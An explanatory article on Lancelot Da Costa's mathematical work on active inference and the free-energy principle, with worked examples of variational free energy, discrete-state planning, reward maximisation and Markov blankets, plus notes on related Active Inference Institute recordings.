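# Lancelot Da Costa's talks and livestreams with the Active Inference Institute

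## Who Da Costa is and what was recorded

Active inference is a theory of perception and action in which an agent (an animal, a person, perhaps a machine) uses a model of the world to predict what it will sense. When a prediction fails, the agent can change its mind or act on the world to make the prediction come true. The theory treats both as one process of statistical inference. It grew out of the work of Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London (UCL).

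Lancelot Da Costa, usually called Lance, is a mathematician who works on the foundations of active inference. The Active Inference Institute, a volunteer-run online organisation, records talks and discussions about the theory. Da Costa is the guest on one of its podcast episodes, and in other sessions people discuss papers Da Costa co-wrote.

### From pure mathematics to the free-energy principle

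In the doctoral thesis *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (Imperial College London, 2023), Da Costa traces the project to a master's-level year in mathematics at Cambridge. A friend mentioned Friston's free-energy principle, the claim that things which persist apart from their surroundings can be described as minimising a quantity called free energy. Da Costa did not understand it at the time but found it exciting.

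Da Costa then did a master's in brain science at UCL, collaborating with Friston. During that year Da Costa came to see the principle as "a physicist's intuition that did not yet admit rigorous mathematical and physical underpinnings", which left room for a mathematician to contribute. Da Costa arranged joint supervision by Friston and Grigorios Pavliotis, an expert in stochastic differential equations, which describe motion that is partly deterministic and partly random.

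The thesis starts from an equation of that kind, dx/dt = f(x) + w, where f is what we know about how a system moves and the noise w represents what we don't know. Statistical mechanics already rests on such equations, so a theory of the brain that begins with one at least starts out consistent with physics. The body of the thesis consists of three papers. One is about entropy production, which measures how different a process looks when run backwards. *Bayesian mechanics for stationary processes* (Da Costa, Friston and colleagues, 2021) examines when the inside of a system can represent what lies outside it. The last is a long exposition of the free-energy principle, with Friston as first author.

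Da Costa acknowledges that much of the mathematics assumes white noise, meaning random kicks with no memory. This assumption suits molecules much better than brains, where the "noise" is usually the output of other processes with patterns of their own. Da Costa spent nearly all of the fourth year on noise with memory, but left the chapter out because, by Da Costa's account, Imperial refused a two-month extension.

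The thesis also leaves out nearly all of Da Costa's work on AI, partly for length. That work is in the separate papers, which include a 2020 synthesis of active inference for agents that face discrete choices. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) compares such agents with ones that maximise reward.

After the doctorate, Da Costa joined VERSES, a company that develops AI based on active inference. Its research lab focuses on probabilistic, model-based approaches to intelligence, according to a contributor's note in *Applying the Free-Energy Principle to Complex Adaptive Systems*. Da Costa has therefore had a professional stake in how active inference compares with other ways of building AI.

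### The institute and its recordings

According to the Active Inference Institute (2024), a group called Team Comm held the first livestream on 28 July 2020. The group began work as the Active Inference Lab in 2021 and registered as a non-profit in Delaware, under its present name, in mid-2022. The Institute's *June 2026 Newsletter* (2026) mentions a weekly textbook group and a sixth symposium planned for November 2026.

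The Active Inference Institute usually covers a paper in several numbered livestreams. The number before the point identifies the paper. Session ".0" gives background, and ".1" and ".2" are group discussions in the following weeks, which the paper's author may join. In the first part of *ActInf Livestream #035* (2022), for example, Daniel Ari Friedman, Dean Tickles and Bleu Knight went through a philosophy paper by Majid Beni. Beni was not there, but Friedman hoped he would join the later sessions. *Active Inference LiveStream 057.2*, the second group discussion of a 2024 paper on how to choose which data to collect, still followed this pattern.

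In guest streams, by contrast, a visitor presents a piece of work. The series had reached number 123 by the time of the Active Inference Institute's *November 2025 Newsletter* (2025). Model streams are about building and computing with active-inference models. On the podcast, Active Inference Insights, host Darius Parvizi-Wayne has long conversations with a guest.

These formats differ a good deal as evidence. A background session shows how a few interested readers understood a paper, which may not be how its author understands it. Friedman told viewers of the Beni session that it was "not a review or a final word". During that session, Knight asked whether experiments that knock out a gene count as dynamic causal modelling (a method for working out which variables drive which), and Friedman worked towards an answer on air. The transcripts also need care, since the one for that session has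 "a cyclic" in several places where the speaker must have meant the opposite, "acyclic".

Da Costa certainly speaks in one institute recording, an episode of the podcast Active Inference Insights. The episode introduces Da Costa as the show's first mathematician and covers topics from the equations of random motion to metacognition. The podcast's feed dates it 30 April 2024, but the conversation may be older because episodes went up on four consecutive days that week.

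Other sessions cover papers that Da Costa co-wrote. The Active Inference Institute held a background session on *Geometric Methods for Sampling, Optimisation, Inference and Adaptive Agents*, a 2022 book chapter by Alessandro Barp, Da Costa, Guilherme França and colleagues, followed by at least two group discussions. The listings don't include speakers, so it is unclear whether Da Costa took part. A third-party video index, *actinf gueststream #026.1*, includes a model stream by Aswin Paul on a paper he wrote with Da Costa and others. The stream is easier to find by title than by number, because the Institute reused its number, 009.1, for a different model stream in 2026.

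One more session is included for its subject, active inference in discrete time. Jesse van Oostrum presented a paper on this, written with Carlotta Langer and Nihat Ay, according to *Talk* (2025), a notice from Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH).

| Does the listing credit Da Costa as a speaker? | Date | Format | Subject | Speakers in the listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30 April 2024 | Podcast, Active Inference Insights | Da Costa's work in general | Da Costa, Darius Parvizi-Wayne |
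| No | Not given | Livestream, background | *Geometric Methods for Sampling, Optimisation, Inference and Adaptive Agents* | None |
| No | Not given | Livestream, second group discussion | The same chapter | None |
| No | Not given | Model stream | *On efficient computation in active inference* | Aswin Paul |
| No | By August 2025 | Podcast | Van Oostrum, Langer and Ay on discrete time | Jesse van Oostrum |

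Searches of the institute's video listings and its transcripts on Zenodo, a public archive, turned up no transcript of the Da Costa episode and no session devoted to the discrete synthesis, the reward paper or the 2021 Bayesian mechanics paper. Recordings of such sessions may well exist. The papers are therefore the better record of the mathematics. Da Costa discusses agency and AI safety at length on a different show, Machine Learning Street Talk.

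### Surprise and free energy

The Active Inference Institute introduces active inference to newcomers with the game of 20 Questions. The player asks a question, uses the answer to narrow down the possibilities, and picks the next question accordingly. The game illustrates half the theory well, but the player can't change the hidden object by asking about it. A cold bedroom is a better example because the person in it can also warm the room.

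Suppose you wake at night feeling cold and can't see from the bed whether the window is open or shut. The state of the window is the hidden state, s, and what you feel is the observation, o. Your prior belief, before you felt anything, was that the window had a 20% chance of being open. You also know that you would feel cold 90% of the time with the window open and 10% of the time with it shut.

Together these numbers make up a generative model, a joint probability distribution P(o,s) over hidden causes and observations. Multiplying them gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for "cold and open" and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for "cold and shut". These add up to 0.26, the total probability of feeling cold.

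Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior belief, which is what you should believe after feeling the cold. The chance that the window is open is now 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%.

Surprise here is a technical term for the negative logarithm of an observation's probability, −log P(o). Less probable observations have higher surprise, whether or not anyone feels startled. With natural logarithms, feeling cold has a surprise of 1.35, and feeling warm, which has probability 0.74, has a surprise of 0.30.

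One more tool is necessary, a measure of how far apart two beliefs are. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a belief Q from a belief P is

D[Q ‖ P] = E_Q[log Q(s) − log P(s)],

where E_Q means the average over hidden states, weighted by Q. It is zero when the beliefs match and positive otherwise. The proof takes a line. Since log x is never more than x − 1, the average of log(P/Q) under Q is never more than the average of P/Q − 1, which is at most zero. The divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because direction matters. From your old belief about the window to your new one it is 0.52, and from the new one to the old it is 0.57.

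Variational free energy puts these pieces together:

F = E_Q[log Q(s) − log P(o,s)].

Q is whatever belief the agent currently holds, right or wrong. To see what F measures, split the joint probability into P(s|o) × P(o), the posterior times the probability of the observation. The second factor does not depend on s, so it comes out of the average:

F = D[Q(s) ‖ P(s|o)] − log P(o).

The last term is the surprise, and the term before it is a divergence, which cannot be negative. So F can never be less than the surprise, which is why people call free energy an upper bound on surprise. The two are equal exactly when Q is the correct posterior.

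We could compute the surprise directly in the bedroom example, but P(o) is a sum over every possible hidden state, and thirty yes-or-no causes already give more than a billion combinations. Computing the bound F requires only the joint model and a belief Q, and the modeller can restrict Q to a family that is easy to work with. A restricted Q may never reach the true posterior, in which case some gap remains between F and the surprise.

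In perception, you start out feeling cold but still holding your old belief, 20% open, and your free energy is 1.86. As you shift towards the posterior, it falls to 1.35 and stops there, because that is the surprise of feeling cold, which thinking can't reduce.

To lower your free energy any further, you have to get out of bed and shut the window. The room warms up, which changes the observation. Under the same model, the surprise is now 0.30, and if you are certain that the window is shut, your free energy is 0.33. Perception closes the gap between free energy and surprise, and action lowers the surprise.

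This calculation assumes that the model's probability of 0.74 for "warm" is both a forecast and a goal. If someone had slept in an unheated tent for a year, and their model made cold the likely observation, they would have no reason to get up according to this calculation. In active inference, the modeller writes an agent's preferences into the generative model as things the agent expects to observe. The calculation also covers only a single moment, after the result is known. Choosing between plans beforehand requires another quantity, expected free energy.

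### A principle and a method

Active inference and the free-energy principle both concern minimising free energy, but *Active Inference As A Model Of Agency* (Da Costa, Sajid, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between them. It describes the free-energy principle as a descriptive framework and active inference as a refinement of it, a normative framework for simulating and modelling agents. Researchers use the principle to show that an existing system's behaviour can be interpreted as inference. To use active inference, they write down a generative model, have an agent minimise free energy under it, and observe what the agent does.

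In its overview, the Active Inference Institute says that active inference characterises every system as an agent, "from elementary particles to planetary ecosystems". Da Costa is more careful about scope and describes a principle that researchers had postulated for biological systems and some physical ones.

Critics also have a reason to separate the free-energy principle from active inference. In *The Markov Blanket Trick* (2021), the subject of another episode of Active Inference Insights, Vicente Raja and colleagues argued that the principle is less general than its supporters claim, and that active inference is not the all-encompassing account of how the process works that they take it to be. Those complaints need different answers. Whether every persisting thing minimises free energy is a question for mathematics and physics, and whether the answer would tell us anything is also debatable.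 An experimenter can test the predictions of an active-inference model of a person or a robot even if the principle turns out to be false for cells.

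## How a discrete agent chooses, and when it maximises reward

*Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) explains how an active-inference agent compares plans before it knows how they will turn out. In the paper, time moves in steps and there are finitely many states, observations and actions. The agent's situation is modelled as a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent makes decisions step by step and gets only noisy observations of the current state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action.

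The usual example is a T-maze. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2024), which van Oostrum later presented on the institute's podcast, describes a version in which an agent starts at the centre. One arm contains a reward and the other a loss, and the agent can't leave an arm once it enters. A cue in a fourth location shows which arm has the reward.

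### The four arrays

The agent's model consists of four arrays of numbers, called A, B, C and D.

A gives the probability of each observation in each state. Each of the eight states is a location plus the side the reward is on. The cue is always right at the cue location and right half the time everywhere else. The agent sees a reward 98% of the time in the correct arm.

B gives the probability of moving from one state to another, with a separate table for each action. D gives the agent's beliefs about where it starts. In the T-maze, the agent learns from its first observation that it is at the centre, but each side still has a 50% chance of holding the reward.

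C holds the preferences. Van Oostrum and colleagues give observations a weight of 3 if they come with a reward, 2 if they come with neither reward nor loss, and 1 if they come with a loss. Separating C from the forecast lets the person in the unheated tent expect to be cold and still prefer to be warm. The synthesis treats C as a prior inside the generative model, while van Oostrum and colleagues treat it as a separate distribution given to the agent.

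### Updating beliefs about states

The exact way to update beliefs is Bayes' rule, applied again at every step:

Q(s_t) ∝ P(o_t|s_t) × Σ P(s_t|s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) Q(s_{t−1}).

The sum over the possible previous states uses B to forecast where the last action led. The agent then multiplies this forecast by the probability of what it saw, given by A, and rescales the results to add up to 1. When the T-maze agent reaches the cue, its belief about the reward jumps from 50% to certainty.

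In the synthesis, Da Costa and colleagues use an approximation instead. The agent keeps a separate belief for every time step, past and future, under every plan. To update one of these beliefs, it adds the log probability of the observation to messages from the beliefs about the previous and next steps, then turns the total back into probabilities. A late observation can therefore also change what the agent believes about the past. But the approximation treats the states at different times as independent under a given plan, and if that is too crude, the agent can jump to conclusions.

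Da Costa and colleagues also interpret the running totals as the average voltage of groups of neurons, and the resulting probabilities as their firing rates. They consider this a hypothesis that still needs rigorous testing.

### Scoring plans

In active inference a policy, written π, is a fixed sequence of actions. The agent gives each policy a score called the expected free energy, where lower is better:

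G(π) = D[Q(s|π) ‖ C(s)] + E_Q[H[P(o|s)]].

The first term is risk, the divergence between the states the agent predicts under the plan and the states it prefers. The second is ambiguity, the average uncertainty about observations given the state. H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero for a certain outcome and log 2 ≈ 0.693 for a fair coin. Turning on the light in a dark room lowers ambiguity because what you see then depends much more clearly on what is there.

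The probability of a policy is proportional to exp(−G), so a policy whose G is lower by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely. Van Oostrum and colleagues have the agent draw a policy at random with these probabilities, carry out its first action, discard the rest and plan again at the next step. In the synthesis, the agent adds up the probabilities of the policies that begin with each possible next action, then takes the action with the highest total.

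Where does curiosity come in? Suppose the preferences are about observations, as in the T-maze. Risk is then the divergence of the predicted observations from the preferred ones, which equals −H[Q(o)] − E_Q[log C(o)]. Adding ambiguity gives

G = −(H[Q(o)] − E_Q[H[P(o|s)]]) − E_Q[log C(o)].

The bracket is the information gain, which is how much the agent expects to learn about the state from an observation. It equals the agent's uncertainty about what it will see, minus the uncertainty that would remain even if it knew the state. The last average is the utility. So an agent that minimises risk plus ambiguity also seeks information, without a separate bonus for it.

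The numbers in van Oostrum and colleagues' maze are simple enough to work out by hand. Here is the score for a single move from the centre, leaving out a constant that all the moves share:

| Move | Information gain | Utility | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the cue | 0.693 | 0.693 | −1.386 |
| Into either arm | 0.595 | 0.549 | −1.144 |
| Stay at the centre | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 |

Going to the cue first scores best, even though the agent gets nothing there that it prefers to staying put. But if the agent scores all sixteen two-move plans step by step and draws one at random, it goes first to the cue only about 32% of the time and to each arm about 26%. An agent that always takes the most likely action goes to the cue every time, so the choice of rule matters a lot when preferences are this mild.

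Whether risk is defined over states or observations also matters. In the synthesis, Da Costa and colleagues allow both and treat the difference as roughly zero, but it can be large. Suppose observations reveal nothing about the state. Every plan then leads to the same predicted observations, so only risk over states can separate a plan that reaches the preferred states from one that doesn't.

The computation needed for this kind of planning grows quickly. With four actions and ten steps, there are already more than a million policies. Da Costa and colleagues suggest dropping a policy as soon as its running score is much worse than the best so far, but acknowledge that this isn't enough for long horizons. They place most hope in a hierarchy in which slow, high-level plans set the context for short, low-level ones.

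### Learning by counting

So far the agent has known A, B and D. When it doesn't, it can learn them by keeping counts. For A, it counts how often each observation occurred with each state, then divides each count by its column's total to get a probability.

The state is hidden, so the agent has to split each count according to its beliefs. In the earlier cold bedroom example, the counts behind "90% cold if open" might be 9 cold nights and 1 warm one, with the reverse for a shut window. If you feel cold and believe there's a 69% chance that the window is open, you add 0.69 to "cold and open" and 0.31 to "cold and shut". The chance of feeling cold then rises from 90% to about 91% with the window open, and from 10% to about 13% with it shut.

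These counts define a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a set of probabilities. Van Oostrum and colleagues note that the true posterior is not a Dirichlet distribution. In the bedroom, it is a mixture of two, one with the counts you would have if the window had been open and one with the counts you would have if it had been shut. Splitting the count approximates this mixture with a single Dirichlet distribution.

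In the synthesis, when an agent is unsure of A, G includes another term called novelty, the expected information gain about A. Each observation's contribution is approximately ½(1/a − 1/a₀), where a is the count for that observation in a given state and a₀ is the total count for that state. With 10 counts out of 20 this is 0.025, and with 100 out of 200 it is 0.0025, so the agent loses interest in what it has already tried many times. Because counts only go up, an agent with years of counts will be slow to notice if the world changes.

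### When this maximises reward

Reinforcement learning, the main rival approach, starts with a reward for each state and looks for actions that maximise the total. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa and colleagues ask when an active-inference agent would choose the same actions. Their standard is Bellman optimality, which means the agent maximises total expected reward, assuming it will also choose its later actions optimally.

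To compare the two, they turn rewards into preferences:

C(s) ∝ exp(βR(s)).

R(s) is the reward in state s, and β says how strongly the agent cares about it. When the agent can see the state there is no ambiguity, so G is just risk. Up to a shared constant,

G = −H[Q(s)] − βE_Q[R(s)].

The agent therefore gets credit for expected reward and also for entropy, that is, for plans whose outcomes are spread out.

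Suppose one action gives a sure reward of 1, while a gamble leads with equal probability to a state with reward 1 or a state with reward 0. The risk of the sure action is −β, and the risk of the gamble is −log 2 − β/2. So the agent prefers the sure reward only if β > 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39.

The agent takes the gamble, which is never better than the sure reward and is worse half of the time, because it is trying to match a distribution. Its preferences work like a target for how often to be in each state. If there are only two states and β = 1, the target is 73% for the rewarding state and 27% for the other, and a 50–50 gamble is closer to that than a certain reward is.

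As β grows, reward gets more weight while the entropy term stays the same size. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in the limit, the action sequence with the lowest G also has the highest expected reward. The result depends on finding the best sequence for each β first and then letting β grow. If you set β to infinity at the start, the preferences are zero outside the most rewarding states. Every plan with any chance of missing those states then has infinite risk, so the agent can't rank a plan with a 90% chance of success above one with a 10% chance.

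If a problem has finitely many sequences, some finite β is always large enough, as 1.39 was in the example, so there is no need to take the limit.

### Why fixed sequences fall short

Even the best fixed sequence of actions can be a bad way to act. Da Costa and colleagues prove that the standard scheme, which scores such sequences, is Bellman-optimal when the agent looks one step ahead, and they explain why this result doesn't extend to longer horizons.

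Suppose you can either take a ticket worth 0.75 or draw a card that is equally likely to be red or black. If you draw, you look at the card and then bet on its colour, winning 1 if you are right and nothing if you are wrong. Drawing is better, because you can be sure of winning 1 once you have seen the card.

But "draw, then bet red" and "draw, then bet black" are fixed sequences, and each wins only half of the time. Each scores −log 2 − β/2, and the ticket scores −3β/4. When β is above 4 log 2 ≈ 2.77, the standard agent takes the ticket. Replanning at every step doesn't help, because the agent has already given up the card. An agent that gives reward less weight does better. With β below 2.77, it draws the card because of the entropy term, then sees the colour and bets correctly.

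Sophisticated inference, a scheme that Friston, Da Costa and others published in 2021, fixes this by scoring one action at a time:

G(a_t|s_t) = D[Q(s_{t+1}|a_t, s_t) ‖ C(s_{t+1})] + E[G(a_{t+1}|s_{t+1})].

The second term is the average score of the next action, assuming the agent will pick the best action for whichever state it reaches. In the card game, the agent works out that it would bet red after a red card and black after a black one. Drawing the card then scores −log 2 − β, which is better than the ticket's score for every positive β.

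With large β, sophisticated inference is the same as backward induction, which Ernst Zermelo used in 1913 to analyse chess. You work out the best action in every possible state at the last decision, then use those answers for the decision before it, and so on back to the start. Da Costa and colleagues show that backward induction produces every Bellman-optimal rule, and that sophisticated inference is therefore Bellman-optimal over any finite horizon.

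"Not beyond one step" means that the standard scheme isn't guaranteed to maximise reward over longer horizons, though it still can. For example, if the outcome of every action is certain, the agent has nothing to react to, so the best fixed sequence of actions is as good as the best rule.

The theorems require states, actions and the horizon to be finite, and the agent must already know the transition probabilities and the rewards. Preferences must have the exponential form above, with β going to infinity, and rewards must add up without discounting later ones. When states are hidden, the agent's inferences must also be exact, and Da Costa and colleagues note that the published version of sophisticated inference doesn't generally meet this condition. They still conclude that sophisticated inference will "vastly outperform" the standard scheme in most reward tasks. That is plausible for tasks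 like the card game, but the theorems don't establish how large the advantage is or how common such tasks are. The theorems also leave out environments that the agent doesn't know yet, which most of reinforcement learning is about.

If several plans have the same expected reward, the agent picks the one with the highest entropy over future states (minus ambiguity, when states are hidden). Da Costa and colleagues describe this as keeping options open. That description is generous in one respect, because entropy measures how unpredictable a plan's result is. A plan that puts the agent in one of two rooms at random has more entropy than a plan that leads to a known room, but it doesn't let the agent choose between the rooms.

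A large β also changes how the agent behaves in the T-maze. Suppose the correct arm is worth 1, the wrong arm is worth −0.9 and everywhere else is worth 0. Going straight to an arm and staying there for two steps has an expected reward of 0.1, while "cue, then left" has 0.05. A standard agent with a large enough β therefore skips the cue, because the information gain in G doesn't grow with β. An agent that plans to react to the cue expects a reward of 1, so it visits the cue first.

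### Does the agent need expected free energy?

Van Oostrum and colleagues take G as given and leave its motivation to other papers. Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, argues that active inference does not need G.

Kenny's alternative is a single divergence of the agent's beliefs about past and future states and observations from its model of them. The agent fixes past observations at what it saw and uses the model to generate future ones. The divergence then splits into a past part, which is ordinary variational free energy, and a future part, which is the divergence of the predicted states from the model's. To plan, the agent calculates the future part for each policy with its preferred states as the target, which gives the earlier risk term without the ambiguity term.

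Kenny also checks where the usual G comes from. The name suggests that it is the average free energy of observations the agent hasn't made yet. Without any approximation, that average is

D[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] + H[Q(o)],

where P(s) is the target. The entropy of observations is ambiguity plus information gain, so this is the usual G plus the information gain. In other words, an agent that really minimised its expected free energy would get a penalty for learning something! Kenny recovers risk plus ambiguity by assuming that future observations won't change the agent's beliefs about future states, which is an awkward assumption behind a score that people value for its curiosity. The version with information gain and utility needs a second approximation, the same one that lets the synthesis swap risk over states for risk over observations. Van Oostrum and colleagues avoid this second step only because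 they define preferences over observations from the start.

I think this is a good objection to the name and to one way of deriving G, but a weaker objection to using G. Da Costa and colleagues also derive G from the physics of systems that settle into a steady state, and a score can be useful whatever its origin.

Kenny's replacement has its own problem in the T-maze. If the agent likes the centre and the cue location equally, their risks are equal, so the divergence gives it no reason to look at the cue. G does give it a reason, because ambiguity is log 2 at the centre, where the cue is random with even odds, and zero at the cue location. Kenny shows that the divergence is always at least as large as a quantity that rewards information gain, but accepts that minimising the divergence doesn't guarantee more information.

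Kenny's second proposal for planning is to treat actions as the output of a hidden process and infer the next one. The search then grows linearly with the planning horizon instead of exponentially. However, the agent has to learn its preferences from suitable training data instead of being given them directly.

When the agent can see the state, Kenny's first planning score and G are identical. An agent using Kenny's score would also take the ticket in the card game, because that score, like G, rates fixed sequences. In the T-maze, an agent that plans to look before it chooses an arm will visit the cue for the reward alone, whether or not its score includes an ambiguity term.

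## When a physical system can be read as making inferences

The agent in the T-maze makes inferences because someone wrote a model for it and programmed it to update its beliefs. In *Bayesian mechanics for stationary processes*, Da Costa and colleagues ask when we can still describe the inside of something nobody programmed, such as a bacterium, as holding beliefs about its surroundings. They combine a statistical boundary with the physics of random motion, and prove that its average internal state then matches the solution to a problem in Bayesian statistics.

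### A steady state that keeps moving

The notes to Active Inference Insights' *Lance Da Costa ~ Mathematics, Time, Selfhood* (2024) list the episode's mathematical topics as "Langevins, Fokker-Plancks, solenoidals and Fisher information metric tensors". All four help explain the 2021 paper.

Da Costa's thesis opens with a Langevin equation, dx/dt = f(x) + w, which describes the random motion of a single system. A Fokker–Planck equation describes how the probability of finding the system in each state changes over time. In a cloud of dots representing a million copies of the system, the Langevin equation describes the path of one dot, and the Fokker–Planck equation describes how the shape of the cloud changes.

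In a steady state the cloud keeps its shape, although every dot in it may still be moving. Let p be the steady distribution. If the matrices Γ and Q don't change from one state to another, the predictable part of the motion splits in two:

f(x) = Γ∇log p(x) + Q∇log p(x).

Here ∇log p(x) points in the direction in which probability rises fastest, and Γ is half the covariance of the noise. The first term carries the system towards more probable states and exactly offsets the scattering caused by the noise. Q is an antisymmetric matrix (swapping its rows and columns flips every sign), so the second term is perpendicular to ∇log p and moves the system along contours of equal probability. This circulation is called solenoidal flow.

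If you play a film of the system backwards, the solenoidal flow reverses, and the rest of the motion looks the same on average. Planets in orbit are close to the extreme case, with circulation and almost no noise, while living things have both.

### The blanket and the map across it

The 2021 paper itself begins with the boundary. Da Costa and colleagues divide the states into external states η, blanket states b and internal states μ. For a bacterium, they suggest the membrane and the protein filaments of the cell's skeleton as the blanket. The blanket is a Markov blanket if

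p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b).

In other words, once you know the state of the blanket, learning the internal state tells you nothing more about the outside.

Most of the paper assumes that the steady state is Gaussian, so an example needs only a few numbers. Let b be the amount of a nutrient at the membrane, η the amount in the water outside and μ the amount of some molecule inside, each measured from its average level so that all three have mean zero. Suppose b has variance 1, covariance 1 with η and covariance 0.5 with μ.

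For b to be a Markov blanket, the covariance between inside and outside has to be 1 × 0.5 / 1 = 0.5, which is the covariance b accounts for. Any other value would mean they are related in a way b doesn't account for.

Given the blanket state b, the average external state is b and the average internal state is 0.5b. If the membrane is at 2, the outside averages 2 and the inside averages 1. The synchronisation map, σ, takes the average internal state to the average external state for the same blanket state. Here it doubles its input, so σ(μ) = 2μ.

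Suppose instead that the covariance between the inside and the blanket is 0. The inside then averages 0 whatever happens at the membrane, while the outside still averages b. The map would have to send 0 to 1 when b is 1 and to 2 when b is 2, so no such map exists.

The general condition is that any two blanket states with the same average internal state must also have the same average external state. The internal states may lose information about the blanket, as long as that information doesn't affect the average external state. For example, many slightly different images on the retina can produce the same signal in the visual cortex, and the condition still holds if the same scene produced them all.

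This condition is often easy to meet. Da Costa and colleagues show that if the couplings between the inside and the blanket are random, and the blanket has no more dimensions than the inside, the map exists with probability 1. Assuming that the system has a Markov blanket is a much stronger assumption.

### Reading the inside as a belief

Once there is a map, each internal state can stand for a belief about the outside. Da Costa and colleagues represent this belief as a Gaussian centred on σ(μ), with the variance of the external state η given b. If η has variance 2 in the example, that conditional variance is 1. When b = 2, the correct posterior has mean 2 and variance 1, which is the belief encoded by an internal state of 1. An internal state of 1.5 encodes a belief centred on 3, whose divergence from the correct posterior is ½ × (3 − 2)² = 0.5.

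The free energy is then

F(b, μ) = D[q_μ(η) ‖ p(η | b)] − log p(b, μ),

where q_μ is the belief that μ encodes. It has the same form as the free energy in the bedroom example, except that the internal state now counts as part of the data. When b = 2, both terms are lowest at μ = 1, the first because the belief is correct there and the second because 1 is the most probable internal state. If μ has variance 1, free energy is about 0.67 higher at 1.5. So the average internal state minimises free energy, which is what variational inference does.

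The Fisher information metric measures the distance between two neighbouring beliefs by how easily one could use data to distinguish them. For Gaussian beliefs with the same variance, the distance is the difference between their centres divided by the standard deviation. Moving the inside from 1 to 1.5 therefore moves the belief by one unit. A large chemical change that hardly altered the encoded belief would count as a small step. *On Bayesian mechanics*, a review Da Costa co-wrote, describes such systems as moving on a space of beliefs.

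The theorem is about the average over many occasions with the same blanket state, so it allows a single bacterium at a single moment to guess very badly. When b = 2, individual internal states scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.87, so the centre of the encoded belief typically misses the right answer by about 1.7. A belief permanently centred on 0 would typically miss by 1. Someone who could see only the inside, and wanted the best guess about the outside, should halve μ rather than double it. With less noise inside, the encoded beliefs would be better.

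### Reading action as control

To include action, Da Costa and colleagues divide the blanket into sensory states, such as receptors, and active states, such as muscles. They show that, for a given sensory state, the average active and internal states also minimise free energy.

Suppose s is how far a body's temperature is above normal, and a is how much the body heats itself. If s has variance 1 and its covariance with a is −0.5, the average action for a given s is −0.5s, so when the body is 2 degrees too warm, it cuts its heating by 1 unit on average. Da Costa and colleagues interpret the steady state as the system's goal, and the action as control that keeps the system there.

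The paper extends the comparison with engineering to PID control (proportional, integral, derivative), in which a controller responds to the current error, the error accumulated so far and the rate at which the error is changing. According to the paper, more than 90% of engineered controllers use PID control or the version without the rate of change. If the sensory signal can be written as a chain of quantities, each driving the one before it, the average active and internal states steer those quantities towards zero in the same way. The strength of each correction follows from the steady state, so nobody has to tune it.

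A steady state doesn't guarantee that a system will recover from a disturbance. A system without noise or damping circles forever along its contour while its free energy rises and falls. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge this case but regard it as unlike living things. In one of their simulations with damping, solenoidal flow at first drives the actions away from the best response but makes the system settle sooner.

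The other topics in the notes to the podcast episode are "eco-niche modelling", time and metacognition. Eco-niche modelling means modelling an organism together with the surroundings it depends on and changes. The paper suggests extensions towards the first two. The external states can include other things with blankets of their own, which makes the world to be inferred more complicated. The internal states can also encode beliefs about where the external states are heading, through their velocity and higher rates of change, as well as where they are now. Metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, would need something more, because the beliefs in the paper are only about external states.

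### How common are Markov blankets?

Some of the argument over Bayesian mechanics is about older derivations. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) identified gaps in them. The 2021 paper is more rigorous because it states its assumptions and proves its results. But it assumes a Markov blanket, so how widely it applies depends on which systems have one.

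A Markov blanket is a fact about correlations, so a physical barrier, which limits what can directly influence what, is not enough to establish one. Da Costa and colleagues give an example in which the inside and outside influence each other directly and a Markov blanket still exists.

The reverse can also happen. Take a chain in which the outside drives the blanket and the blanket drives the inside:

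dη/dt = −η + w₁, db/dt = η − b + w₂, dμ/dt = b − μ + w₃.

If each noise term is strong enough for η to have variance 1, then in the steady state b has variance 1.5 and covariances of 0.5 with the outside and 0.875 with the inside. For b to be a Markov blanket, the covariance between inside and outside would have to be 0.5 × 0.875 / 1.5 ≈ 0.29, but it is 0.25. They differ because the inside is still responding to the blanket's recent states, which can't be fully inferred from its present state.

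If every link in the chain worked equally in both directions, weakly enough for the system to settle, the blanket would hold exactly. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) worry about this kind of symmetry in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* They studied weakly coupled linear systems, the simplest that can have the required dynamics, and found that the blanket condition and the absence of solenoidal coupling across the boundary hold only in a very narrow range of parameters. Suitable systems have to lack asymmetries between perception and action, and living things are full of them. Aguilera and colleagues expect nonlinear systems to do no better.

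In *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, Heins and Da Costa (2022) accept that a lack of direct influence doesn't always guarantee a Markov blanket, and work out when it does. If there is no solenoidal flow between different groups of states, this guarantees the blanket. In a less restrictive case, solenoidal flow may link external states with sensory states, and active states with internal states, but it can't link states in one pair with states in the other. The blanket then exists exactly when the products of the solenoidal links from external to sensory states and the statistical links from sensory to internal states sum to zero.

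Heins and Da Costa argue that this could be common in large systems. If each state interacts with only a few neighbours, the two sets of links will rarely overlap, and the sum will usually be zero. They leave open whether real systems are like this, since that depends on which systems you consider typical. The assumption is hardest to accept for a sensor, because a sensor is useful only if it connects the outside to the inside.

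Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) also replied to Aguilera and colleagues' critique, in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*. Both were then at VERSES, as was Heins. The two sides overlap, however, because Beren Millidge co-wrote both the critique and *On Bayesian mechanics*.

### From states to paths

Aguilera and colleagues have another objection, which would apply even if Markov blankets were everywhere. Earlier derivations used the average motion of a system, given its present blanket state, to predict how its average state changes, but the average state depends on the system's history.

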